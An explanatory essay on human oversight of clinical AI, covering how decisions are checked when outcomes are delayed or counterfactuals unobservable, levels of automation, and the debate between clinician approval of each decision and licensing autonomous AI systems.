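# Human oversight of AI decisions when outcomes are delayed or counterfactuals are unobservable

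## What it takes to check a decision made by an AI

Human oversight of an AI system means that people monitor what the system does and intervene when it causes harm or is about to. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define this as a deliberate activity and judge its success by whether harms become rarer and less severe. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems that the Act classes as high-risk. In medicine, AI systems warn of patients who may deteriorate, draft replies to patients' messages and adjust insulin doses. Courts, child protection agencies and lenders use risk scores for decisions that can affect a person's life just as seriously.

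Human oversight of AI decisions requires someone who can tell a good decision from a bad one. Sometimes this is easy. A pharmacist can check a proposed dose against the drug's label in about a minute. It is harder when the result arrives years later, when checking takes nearly as long as doing the work, or when the answer depends on what would have happened under a different decision. People disagree about how much independence an AI should have in these harder cases, and the disagreement is hard to follow without a few distinctions.

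### Output, process and outcome

The ground truth of a decision is the fact or outcome used to judge whether it is right or wrong. There is usually more than one candidate, because a reviewer can judge a decision by its output, the process that led to it, or what happened to the patient.

An output check compares the AI's answer with a reference, such as a laboratory result or a second expert's reading of the same scan. The method is older than AI. *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (Donabedian, 2005; first published in 1966) describes investigators who asked competent judges to re-examine the films and slides behind hospital diagnoses. In one hospital, the pathologist had reported overgrowth in 60 to 65 percent of tissue samples from the womb lining, but the true figure was 5 to 8 percent.

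But the reference can itself be wrong. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which AI models and human staff extracted the same quality measures from hospital records. In nearly half of the disagreements, the staff were wrong and the AI was right. An evaluator who took the staff's answers as the truth would have counted every disagreement as an AI error.

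In a process check, a reviewer judges whether the decision-maker followed accepted steps, such as ordering the appropriate tests, justifying the diagnosis and carrying out the procedure competently. Donabedian considered such judgments "less stable and less final" than judgments based on outcomes, but thought they might better show whether a doctor practises medicine properly. A doctor who reasons well from a faulty laboratory report passes a process check even if the diagnosis is wrong.

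For an AI, the nearest equivalent is the trace, a log of the steps the system took. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three user studies with an AI agent that operates a computer, and tested a new way of displaying its trace to people looking for errors in its answers. Participants grew more confident in their verdicts, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. The tasks were question answering, not clinical work, but the result is a reason not to assume that reviewers who can see the steps can also judge them.

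An outcome check tests whether the patient did better. Donabedian regarded outcomes as the "ultimate validators" of medical care, but he saw several problems with using them. Many things besides care affect outcomes. Some outcomes take decades to appear, which is too late for the people who needed the appraisal. And a poor result, even across many patients, does not show which step went wrong.

A review of the decision itself can conflict with a review of its outcome. An AI may read a scan correctly and recommend the treatment that every guideline supports, and the patient may still die, while another patient may recover after the wrong dose.

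### Three obstacles

Outcome delay is the time between making a decision and knowing its result. Researchers often shorten the wait with a proxy outcome, an early measure used in place of the one that matters. A cancer screening programme can count the tumours it detects this year, whereas a fall in cancer deaths takes much longer to appear. The proxy helps only to the extent that it correlates with the real outcome, and someone has to establish that separately.

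Verification cost is the time, skill and money needed to tell whether an AI output is correct. Poursoltan and colleagues suggest that hospitals estimate it from software logs, which record how long clinicians spend reviewing and editing an AI's drafts. But a quick approval may mean either that the draft was good or that the clinician accepted it without enough scrutiny, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

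Checking a summary can take a lot of work. To notice that it omits something important, the reviewer has to know what the full record contains, and the surest way to know is to read it. Donabedian described the same difficulty with human staff. Assessors of medical care wanted less skilled workers to prepare abstracts of patients' charts so that scarce experts could concentrate on the evaluation. But deciding what belongs in an abstract takes judgment, and he found little information on how well abstracts compared with an expert's reading of the chart.

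The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same person under a different decision. It takes a little notation, which goes back to the statistician Jerzy Neyman in 1923 and which Donald Rubin later extended. For one patient and one treatment, write Y(1) for the outcome if the patient receives the treatment and Y(0) for the outcome if the patient goes without it. Let the outcome be 1 if the patient is alive after a month and 0 if not. The effect of the treatment on this patient is then

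Y(1) − Y(0),

which equals 1 if the treatment saves the patient, 0 if it makes no difference to survival and −1 if it kills. Calculating the effect requires both terms. But the patient either receives the treatment or does not, and the month passes only once. If T is 1 for a treated patient and 0 for an untreated one, the outcome that enters the hospital's records is

Y = T × Y(1) + (1 − T) × Y(0),

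and whichever value T takes, the formula multiplies one of the two potential outcomes by zero. Suppose the patient receives the drug and lives, so that Y(1) = 1. If Y(0) is 0, the drug saved a life. If Y(0) is 1, the patient would have lived anyway. The hospital's records look identical in both cases, and neither patience nor expertise will separate them with certainty.

A treatment's effect is easier to estimate for a group than for an individual. If a coin toss decides who receives the treatment, the treated and untreated groups otherwise differ only by chance, and the gap between their average outcomes estimates the average of Y(1) − Y(0). In a trial where 80 of 100 treated patients survive, against 70 of 100 untreated patients, the treatment may save ten patients in every hundred and harm nobody, or it may save thirty and kill twenty. Either would produce the same totals. A trial can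 therefore support a policy of treating such patients without establishing that the decision was right for any one of them.

People can check a prediction by waiting to see whether the predicted event occurs, but only as long as nobody acts on the prediction. Poursoltan and colleagues point out that if an alert leads to treatment and the treatment prevents the bad outcome, the link between high risk scores and bad outcomes weakens. The model then looks worse because its alerts are helping. Hospitals can avoid this distortion with silent deployment, in which they run the AI on live cases but hide its outputs from the staff. Silent deployment measures how well the model predicts outcomes under usual care, but not whether acting on the predictions would improve those outcomes. The missing information is even more obvious in bail decisions, because a court never learns whether a defendant it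 kept in jail would have returned for trial. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels.

The three obstacles are independent, in the sense that a decision can face any one of them without the others.

| Decision | Outcome delay | Verification cost | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting an insulin dose | Hours | Low: a sensor measures blood glucose | Unseen, but similar doses on other days offer a fair comparison |
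| Reading a mammogram as normal | Possibly years, if a missed cancer must grow before anyone finds it | Modest for a second reading | Not needed to establish whether a cancer was present |
| Summarising a long record | None: the facts are already in the record | High: the reviewer must read the record | Not needed |
| Stopping life support | Usually short | Low: the death is plain | Never seen: nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered |

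The entries depend on the standard used. According to Gaube and colleagues, the aims of automated insulin delivery include avoiding dangerously low blood glucose and preventing long-term damage to blood vessels. A patient can check the first aim the same day, but the outcome for the second takes as long to appear as the outcome of cancer screening. Labeling a whole field of medicine "easy to check" or "hard to check" is therefore a mistake unless the label specifies what the check is for.

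These problems also have different remedies. Waiting removes an outcome delay, although the hospital may have replaced the software by then. More staff or better tools can make verification easier. Neither waiting nor added resources can supply the missing potential outcome. The only substitute is to compare the patient with other patients or with the same patient at another time.

### How far the AI acts by itself

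Autonomy also comes in degrees. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the range from fully manual to fully automatic work into ten levels, which *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) reproduces. At level 1 the computer gives no help. It offers options at level 2, a shortlist at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto before it proceeds. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person. At level 8 it informs the person only if asked, at level 9 only if it decides to, and at level 10 it ignores the person altogether.

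Ten levels are more than most medical questions need. Four steps cover the cases that matter:

- The AI advises, and a person decides and acts. An alert that a patient may be deteriorating is an example.
- The AI acts after approval. It drafts a reply to a patient, say, and the reply goes out once a clinician has accepted it.
- The AI acts with later review. It might conduct routine calls to patients, with staff examining selected conversations afterwards.
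- The AI acts alone, and no person routinely reviews its decisions.

People usually stay involved even at the last step. In the automated workflows that Poursoltan and colleagues describe, the AI passes unresolved cases to staff, and the hospital monitors safety and measures how much work those cases create.

A level of autonomy applies to a task rather than to a whole product. Parasuraman and colleagues separated four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing it) and allowed one system to have a different level for each. For example, the insulin systems that Gaube and colleagues discuss adjust the background supply of insulin by themselves, often while the user sleeps, but rely on the user to initiate the dose for a meal.

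### Review before action and review after action

The largest change on the ten-level scale comes between level 5, where a person must approve the AI's decision, and level 6, where a person can veto it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares an approval requirement to a gate and a veto to a switch. If the approver is absent, nothing happens, but if the person with the veto is absent, the decision still goes ahead. The scale presents this change as one more increment, whereas Baum and Laux consider it a difference in kind.

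The usual names for the two arrangements, "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", are unreliable. Poursoltan and colleagues reserve "on the loop" for cases where the AI acts first and staff look later. Baum and Laux use it more broadly, for a live veto and even for limits that people set in advance. The terms "review before action" and "review after action" are clearer. In the first, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. In the second, the AI acts first and a person checks all or some of its decisions later. Review before action can still happen hours after the AI makes a decision, as when a clinic holds the day's decisions until a doctor approves the batch that evening. A veto window is a hybrid, because a person can intervene in time but the system proceeds if nobody does.

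Reviewing an AI's decision after it has been carried out can protect the patient in question only while the decision can still be corrected. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* (2026) argues that, for AI systems that manage care over many steps, a right to override the system gives no effective control once the time for correction has passed. It proposes automatically suspending or narrowing the AI's permissions before then, while clinicians still have time to notice the problem, reconstruct what happened and act. This design has not been tested.

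Later review can also help future patients by exposing faults that developers then fix. Hospitals can do this with a sampling audit, in which reviewers check a random share of decisions to estimate the error rate of the rest. The three obstacles also apply to audits, however. If the auditors have no ground truth for the cases in their sample, they can count how often they disagree with the AI, but not how often the AI was wrong.

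### Reviewers need feedback too

According to *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* (2026), existing governance frameworks do not clearly define how human oversight should scale as clinical AI acts more independently, or what level of review remains meaningful.

It makes intuitive sense to have a person review a decision that nobody can soon verify. A clinician, for example, can examine the process when the outcome is years away, and may know things about the patient that were never recorded. But clinicians also learn from results. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection problem, in which the reviewer gathers cues until there is enough evidence to intervene. Monitoring suffers when the cues are hidden or late, and feedback on past outcomes helps reviewers interpret them correctly. Gaube and colleagues also count missing feedback among the causes of eroding expertise.

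A small field study gives some idea of what reviewing without feedback is like. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed logs of an AI assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. Each tutor commented on at least five conversations a week, but the researchers used the comments to update the assistant only once. Changes to the software made the work more stimulating, but the tutors remained unsure whether their corrections mattered, and the researchers concluded that no interface could make up for the missing feedback. The study examined the tutors' experience and not their accuracy, so it doesn't show whether they also became worse at finding errors.

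A doctor who approves an AI's normal mammogram readings may wait years to learn of a mistake, and a doctor who approves the withdrawal of life support will never learn what would have happened if it had continued. The main positions on oversight differ on whether the lack of timely feedback is a reason for more human review or whether it makes the reviewer less reliable too.

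## The case for a clinician approving every consequential decision

Professional bodies in American medicine want a doctor involved in every clinical decision that matters, whether or not its result is easy to check. In June 2026, delegates of the American Medical Association (AMA) voted to seek laws on AI that works autonomously or semiautonomously in diagnosis, prescribing and care management. *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026) lists the conditions they want, including that the tool belong to a physician-led team, be "used at the direction of the treating physician" and come with auditable data on its safety and efficacy. The proposal came from the Texas Medical Association. Philip Bernard, who chairs its committee on AI, wants "a physician who is actively engaged in any kind of clinical decision making" (Pierce, *AI Coverage Decisions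 Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*).

The American College of Physicians took a similar position two years earlier. *New policy recommends AI tech should augment physician decision-making, not replace it* (Medical Xpress, 2024) reports that the college accepts that AI could transform health care but holds that it should not replace physicians' decisions. State medical boards license and discipline doctors, so their federation started with the doctor's duties. It advised in 2024, as TechTarget reported, that physicians who choose to use AI are responsible for how they respond to its recommendations. In December 2026, the federation called for stricter oversight of AI that diagnoses conditions or renews prescriptions, according to *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI* (Landi, 2026).

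None of this quite amounts to a rule that a clinician must approve every consequential decision before it takes effect. A doctor can direct an AI by signing each prescription it proposes or, arguably, by telling it once to renew any prescription that meets certain criteria. The AMA left some room here in the framework it published in October 2026 for AI agents that take on clinical functions. The physician Azra Bihorac quotes the framework's main principle in Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026): "Clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance." The AMA would authorise an AI system for a defined clinical function, but insists that this is not a licence to practise medicine. A month later it adopted a policy, announced in its *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, that AI cannot hold a physician's licence.

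Others make human override a condition of using the system. Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, write about diagnostic AI in sub-Saharan Africa. They consider a deployment irresponsible unless a patient or clinician can have a professional review the AI's output before anyone acts on it, "regardless of the system's technical performance". This too is weaker than requiring approval of every case, because review happens only on request.

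At full strength, these groups' reasons would support the strict rule. Some of the reasons assume that the reviewing clinician will catch the AI's mistakes. Others would apply even if the AI were more accurate than the clinician, which is no longer far-fetched. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* describes an opinion piece in the medical journal JAMA in which Zeke Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and his co-authors argue that generative AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five cognitive tasks, including diagnosis and choosing treatment, and that keeping humans in the loop may make outcomes worse.

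### Arguments that need the reviewer to catch errors

If an error won't become apparent in time to correct it, the last chance to stop it is before the decision takes effect. The AMA's science council came close to making this argument in June, when it reported that nobody has yet established AI's full long-term effect on patient outcomes.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an AI makes 200 decisions a week, gets 1 in 100 of them wrong, and nobody learns which ones for three years. By the time the first results arrive, it has made 31,200 decisions and 312 errors. If each result had arrived the next day, staff could have noticed the pattern after a handful of errors. A clinician who reviewed every decision and caught half the errors would have spared 156 patients.

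But the same clinician will sometimes overrule the AI when it is right. If this happens in 2 percent of the 30,888 correct decisions, the review adds about 618 new errors. It is then worthwhile only if an error that slips through does about four times as much harm as a mistaken reversal. In general, write e for the share of the AI's decisions that are wrong, c for the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects and f for the share of correct decisions that the reviewer spoils. Let H be the harm from an uncorrected error and h the harm from a mistaken reversal. Review does more good than harm when

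c × e × H > f × (1 − e) × h.

As the AI improves, e falls, so the left side shrinks and the right side grows slightly. The last-chance argument is therefore strongest when the AI is mediocre and the reviewer is good. Real reviewers may not be good enough, since the studies of how well they catch errors are not all encouraging.

The argument from irreversible harm concerns H. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes that the governance of clinical AI should tighten as consequences become more serious and harder to reverse. In Brown and Yamoah's example from tuberculosis screening, software wrongly clears a patient with active disease, who goes home untreated and may infect other people. A later audit might find the mistake in time to treat the patient, but it cannot undo any infections. When H is this large, even a reviewer who catches few errors may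 be worth having.

Precaution doesn't always favour requiring approval, though. If a patient with a fast-moving infection waits an hour for a doctor to approve antibiotics, the damage done in that hour may be permanent too. Some decisions are also easy to reverse. Staff can easily correct an AI's decision to call a patient back for a second scan, but a decision to send the patient home may be harder to correct. A hospital could let the software order second scans by itself and require a clinician's signature before it sends a patient home. Precaution supports requiring approval for particular actions, which someone has to identify.

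A clinician may also know things about a patient that the AI does not. In an AMA statement, chief executive John Whyte said that patients deserve decisions guided by a physician "who understands their individual needs". A doctor may have noticed that a patient looks frailer than last month, or heard from a daughter that her father stopped taking his tablets. These details may not be in the record. Knowing them could let the clinician improve on the decisions of an AI that is more accurate on average.

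This is a good argument for review by a doctor who has met the patient. It is much weaker for a doctor who works through a queue of approvals and sees only the record that the AI has already processed. The argument may also weaken with time. Emanuel and his co-authors say that AI now rivals or outperforms doctors at several tasks, including gathering information from patients, and a system that talks to the daughter will receive the information about the tablets. The doctor would then have an advantage only in learning what requires a physical examination or long acquaintance, or what patients will tell only a person.

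### Arguments that would survive a more accurate AI

Many medical choices have no correct answer for an AI to find. An operation may give a patient a better chance of living ten years but carry a fair risk of incontinence, and two patients with identical scans can reasonably choose differently. The AMA's *Defining the physician's role in the digital and AI era of medicine* lists shared decision-making as an enduring responsibility. Liu and Liu argue that technical metrics can inform, but not settle, choices about which errors to tolerate or how to use scarce attention. Waiting for the outcome would not settle the patient's choice either, because a patient who has the operation and regrets it did not necessarily choose wrongly.

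It is less clear that such choices need a clinician's approval. The values at stake are the patient's, so the useful safeguard is a conversation with the patient. A doctor who approves a recommendation without one only adds a second set of values to those built into the software. People also often make the most important value choices before any patient arrives. In Liu and Liu's example, an AI sorts referrals by urgency. Somebody had to decide what counts as urgent, and that decision moves some patients up the queue and others down. Liu and Liu call it an "unclaimed decision" if nobody takes responsibility for justifying it publicly. A doctor who approves each referral would only be applying the existing definition of urgency.

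Brown and Yamoah base their case on consent. They argue that when an AI analyses a patient's data and produces a diagnosis, it performs a medical act, so ordinary principles of consent give the patient the right to know about it, refuse it or seek a human review. They describe chest X-ray software for tuberculosis in Tanzania, which scored 0.84 in an early validation study, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of patients with and without the disease. They report that patients do not learn that software has read their X-ray and have no formal way to ask for a clinician's opinion. In Zambia, similar software matched the performance of radiologists, but patients had no such recourse there either. Brown and Yamoah conclude that better accuracy would not fix the problem, because patients would still lack the information and recourse that consent requires.

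Liu and Liu cite a 2023 survey in which 62.7 percent of American adults rated it "very true" that notification of AI use in their care is important, and two British citizens' juries, of 18 people each, that preferred accuracy to explainability in the health care scenarios they considered. People may want to know that an AI is involved without wanting a less accurate decision in exchange. Consent requires disclosure and a real chance to decline. A patient who understands the arrangement and would rather have the AI's answer today than a doctor's next month has also consented, and a rule that a doctor must approve every decision would override that patient's choice.

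Bihorac argues from answerability, comparing two kinds of licence. The Cicero Institute, a policy group, has drafted a bill under which states would license companies to provide care through AI, sometimes without a human supervising each case. The state could fine such a company or revoke its licence. A physician's licence, by contrast, binds a person whom others can examine, discipline and ask to explain a choice. Medical boards appear to take a similar view. *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (Brad Sherman Regulatory Conference, 2026) reports that Washington's medical commission is drafting a policy that only humans can hold licences.

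Having someone answer for a decision matters most when nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. If a family asks why a hospital withdrew life support, no result can prove the decision right. The family can only examine the reasons, and software-generated reasons are not enough unless a person answers for them and has something to lose if they were careless. This would be true even if the AI made such decisions better than any doctor. But a person can answer for decisions without approving each one. A senior doctor answers for a ward where trainees make many choices without the senior doctor seeing them. The argument establishes that a named person must be responsible and able to intervene, but not that a clinician must approve every consequential decision.

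### Too few clinicians

In much of the world, no clinician is available to approve each decision. The makers of the tuberculosis software designed it to work without a trained reader on site because radiologists are scarce where the disease is common. Brown and Yamoah note that some patients in Ghana may learn whether to seek care mainly from a chatbot on a mobile phone. If regulators required a clinician to approve every output, many of these patients would get no reading or advice, or would get it too late to help.

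Brown and Yamoah reply that human review should not be a luxury for rich health systems, and they ask only for review on request, which takes far fewer staff. They leave it to future research whether under-resourced clinics can provide even this. But a patient whom the software wrongly clears of tuberculosis has little reason to ask for a second opinion. Review on request protects consent and gives the patient someone to turn to, but it does little to catch errors that nobody suspects, which are the errors that make delayed outcomes dangerous.

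Some supporters of the strict rule distrust exceptions, even for routine tasks or places with too few doctors. Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026) warns that even narrow pilots with temporary supervision can quickly turn into autonomous decision-making with less involvement from doctors. Clear lines are easier to defend than thresholds. The worry is reasonable for a hospital that saves money every time it drops a reviewer, but it doesn't apply to a clinic that never had one.

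Critics also suspect doctors of protecting their trade. The Cicero Institute's bill requires oversight to serve public health and not "the economic interests of traditional healthcare professions". Bihorac replies that the bill's cap on damages and its insurance mandates serve the economic interests of AI companies. Both suspicions may be correct, but neither affects whether a tuberculosis patient is safer with a second reader.

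### Blame without control

A more damaging objection is that approval moves the blame to the doctor without giving the doctor control. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) describes a "double bind" in American malpractice law, in which physicians are responsible both when they follow a harmful recommendation and when they ignore a helpful one. It also cites an earlier argument by Habli and others that nobody involved in AI-assisted care fully meets the traditional conditions of moral accountability, which philosophers usually take to be some control over what happens and some understanding of it. A doctor with a minute to approve the output of a system that nobody can fully explain has too little of both. Drawing on 20 interviews with developers, clinicians and researchers in the United States, the paper adds that people disagree about what "agentic"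 AI means, which makes it easier for developers, hospitals and regulators to shift responsibility to others.

The AMA's October 2026 brief on liability, as summarised by Nonalgorithmic, ties accountability to each party's authority, information and ability to prevent harm. Developers are responsible for what they build, health systems for where and how they use it, and physicians for the clinical judgement they can meaningfully exercise. This is fairer than holding whoever signed last responsible for everything.

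It also means the strict rule demands much more of hospitals. If the doctor had no time to read the record, or no practical way to refuse, then by the AMA's standard the doctor did not exercise meaningful judgement and should not carry the blame. The patient then has a signature on the chart but no person who can explain the decision, which is the problem the argument from answerability started with. To avoid this, a hospital would have to give reviewers enough time and information to reach their own view of each case, and the authority to act on it.

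## The case for testing and licensing the system instead of reviewing each decision

A hospital that cannot give reviewers that much time can instead test the AI thoroughly before use, monitor it afterwards, and stop asking anyone to approve each decision. Some people favour this because they think AI is becoming better than doctors, so doctors' corrections will soon do more harm than good. Others don't claim this, but think that a busy clinician is a poor safeguard against faulty software and that developers and hospitals should be responsible for making it safe.

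### When the AI is better than its reviewer

In August 2026, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues argued in JAMA for letting AI act alone (*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*). They think AI already matches or beats doctors at five tasks: getting the relevant information from a patient, listing the possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen because AI is improving quickly, while doctors who rely on it may lose skills.

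Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes several of the studies that advocates cite. In 159 simulated consultations, physicians judged AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients, better than human doctors. It received favourable ratings for drawing out the patient's complaint 97 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the doctors. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60 percent of 377 complex cases. On a subset of 302 cases, 20 internal medicine specialists did so 15.9 percent of the time. In a test on 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians did, though the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

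Emanuel and colleagues make the more contentious argument that once an AI consistently beats doctors at a task, adding a doctor to correct its errors makes the results worse. They cite pooled human-AI experiments that found this pattern. One explanation they offer is that people distrust and override algorithmic advice even when they know it is more accurate. This happened in about three quarters of the studies on the subject, and highly trained experts did it most. The other is that doctors may lose the skills they need to correct the AI, as some endoscopists who use AI during colonoscopies already have.

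In an interview for Southwick's *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), Emanuel gave the example of an AI that is right 99.9 percent of the time, which means it makes 100 errors in 100,000 decisions. A reviewer who catches half of them prevents 50 errors. Wrongly overruling 50 of the 99,900 correct decisions, or about 1 in 2,000, would cancel that gain, and few people are careful enough to avoid doing so. If the AI is that accurate, Emanuel's case against the reviewer holds unless a missed error does far more harm than a mistaken reversal.

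*Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (epocrates, 2026) reports that the case for autonomous AI makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. It also reports a forecast that superior autonomous AI will probably be ready for "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030". Emanuel and Baker-Butler repeated this forecast in a September 2026 opinion piece for STAT, *Autonomous AI will beat AI-assisted physicians at some medical tasks by 2030*.

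They also admit that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases. Southwick quotes the cardiologist Eric Topol, who concluded that the case for AI's superiority "remains unproven". Emanuel answers that regulation, liability and payment rules prevent more tests on real patients.

One study they cite did use real patients. Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026) reports that an AI system at Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital, gave optimal treatment recommendations in 77.1 percent of 461 cases, against 67.1 percent for physicians. Emanuel and Baker-Butler rely on this study in their reply to the physician Robert Wachter, included in his *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026). Wachter accepts that AI often does better than doctors when given a curated set of facts, but doubts that patients know which facts matter. He cites an Oxford study in which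 AI diagnosed much less accurately when laypeople described the case than when it received a prepared summary. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that those laypeople were describing somebody else's symptoms. At Cedars-Sinai, the AI questioned the patients itself and still did better than physicians who could see its recommendations.

This is a fair answer, but the visits were easy. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* points out that they were virtual urgent care visits, mainly for respiratory and urinary complaints, and that in 21 percent of cases the AI was not confident enough to make a recommendation. Experienced physicians decided which recommendations were right, so the scores measure expert opinion of the advice, not whether patients recovered sooner.

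Critics also point to the authors' financial interests. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and his father, Vinod Khosla, has invested in Curai and OpenAI. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* adds that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with a health care portfolio, and criticizes JAMA's press release for calling an opinion piece a "peer-reviewed study". The oncologist Vinay Prasad replies that people who profit from what they recommend write most of JAMA's essays.

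Such interests matter most where the authors had to use judgement, for instance in choosing which studies to count. They set aside a pooled analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of those studies used older versions of ChatGPT. That is defensible, since current models are much better. But testing a better model on simulated patients still doesn't show how it would perform with real ones.

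### Why a busy clinician is a weak safeguard

The case for system-level oversight holds even if the AI is no better than doctors. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes a doctor who sees a benign cyst on a patient's thyroid ultrasound, while an AI tool flags the same lump as highly suspicious. If the doctor accepts the AI's reading, the patient may undergo unnecessary and harmful procedures. A doctor who overrides it must document and justify the choice, reassure the patient, and face liability if the AI turns out to be right.

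The doctor also learns less from overriding the AI than from agreeing with it. A biopsy will usually show within days whether the lump is cancerous. If the doctor decides against a biopsy, a mistake may not be discovered for years. The paperwork, the fear of a lawsuit and the wish to know whether the lump is cancerous all push the doctor towards agreeing with the AI.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before acting on them. Toro-Tobon and colleagues think this advice rests on the "fragile assumption" that clinicians can care for patients and reliably catch a complex system's errors at the same time. *Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh and colleagues, 2026) calls such review "symbolic reassurance" and argues that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often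 reduce it to cursory approval.

Even with more time, doctors would miss some faults that show up only across many cases. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarises an article by the legal scholar W. Nicholson Price, which describes software for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays. The software worked well at the hospital that developed it but failed at others, because it had learned to recognise features of that hospital's physical environment instead of signs of disease. Comparing error rates at several hospitals could reveal this fault, which a doctor looking at one X-ray and one plausible answer could hardly notice.

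Price wants the FDA and national medical organisations to test AI systems under minimal oversight by clinicians, as tools that could work where little medical expertise is available. Once a system is on the market, experts would audit random samples of its work. He also wants hospitals to test systems locally, but notes that many smaller ones lack the staff to do so and rely on their clinicians instead. While clinicians remain in the loop, he would give them training and a clear, limited role.

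Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen would keep the clinician's judgement but hold the institution responsible for making it effective. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists their four conditions: the clinician must understand the system, have enough time to judge its output, be entitled to disagree with it, and be able to step in and stop it in practice. Hospitals would have to ensure these conditions from the time they buy a system until they retire it.

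These four conditions are useful because a manager can check whether a hospital meets them, for example by finding out how many minutes reviewers have for each case and whether anyone has ever stopped the system. But a clinician who meets all four may still be unable to tell whether a particular output is right. Knowing the system should include knowing how often it is wrong about similar patients, and the hospital doesn't have that figure if outcomes take years.

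Even the AMA, which wants a physician involved in clinical decisions, would shift some of the liability for AI errors away from physicians. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the AMA called for laws to protect physicians from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. The AMA also wants organisations that require staff to use a particular product to be responsible for resulting errors. This makes most sense if physicians often cannot prevent the harm themselves.

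### How an AI would earn a licence

If a doctor's signature does not make an AI safe, another safeguard is needed. Two groups have proposed licensing AI much as states license doctors. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and colleagues, 2025) notes that the FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks. General-purpose models fit the clearance process badly because one company may build a model, another adapt it and a third extend it. *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, 2026) addresses agents that make care decisions without a clinician reviewing each case. Wachter supports licensing even though he doubts that AI alone will provide the best care.

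Both schemes begin with an examination. Bressman and colleagues propose national board examinations for AI that cover a predefined set of competencies. Bergman described a pass mark in an interview with Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania. The AI would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination and take any relevant specialty examinations.

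An AI that passes would then work under supervision, as new doctors do during residency. Bressman and colleagues propose running this pilot in accredited "implementation centers". Bergman and colleagues propose that the AI treat a set number of patients in the clinic where it will work, and that clinicians review its cases.

The licence would define the AI's scope of practice, including what it may do, for which patients and with how much autonomy. Bergman's example is a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its physicians. An AI there might take histories and recommend next steps but need a clinician to prescribe, and it would hand over any case that looked serious or fell outside its scope. In the other scheme, according to a separate Penn LDI article, each hospital's AI committee would also decide which licensed functions to allow locally and could switch the system off if its results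 fell below a threshold.

Bergman and colleagues want licences to expire unless they are renewed every year or two, with monitoring between renewals. Bressman and colleagues want developers to rerun updated benchmarks every year and report measures of clinical performance.

Under Bressman and colleagues' scheme, digital licensing boards would handle complaints. They could put a system on probation, require a patch, or suspend or revoke its licence, and they would keep a public database of disciplined models. For a restricted licence or a riskier function, the supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable. As the AI gained autonomy, liability would shift to the developer.

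Bergman and colleagues propose that Congress create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight. Developers' fees would fund the office, and its certification would bind the states. The Cicero Institute's model state bill is much looser. Nonalgorithmic reports that under the bill, a company would automatically get a provisional licence, on its own sworn statement, if the state took more than 90 days to decide.

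### What the examination can measure

A licence can be no more reliable than the measurements behind it. A written examination checks outputs against an answer key, which records what examiners believe to be correct. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) compares studies of AI reasoning to physicians' licensing examinations. Both isolate complex reasoning, and the studies do not reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice.

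Medicine has long licensed people without first measuring their effect on patients' survival. But examiners can assume that a human candidate, unlike software, has ordinary abilities that the exam doesn't test, such as noticing that a patient is struggling to breathe. A fault in a licensed model also recurs in every clinic that uses it, whereas a doctor's bad habit harms that doctor's own patients. The clinics' combined records could expose the fault sooner than one doctor's records would, if somebody can recognise the errors.

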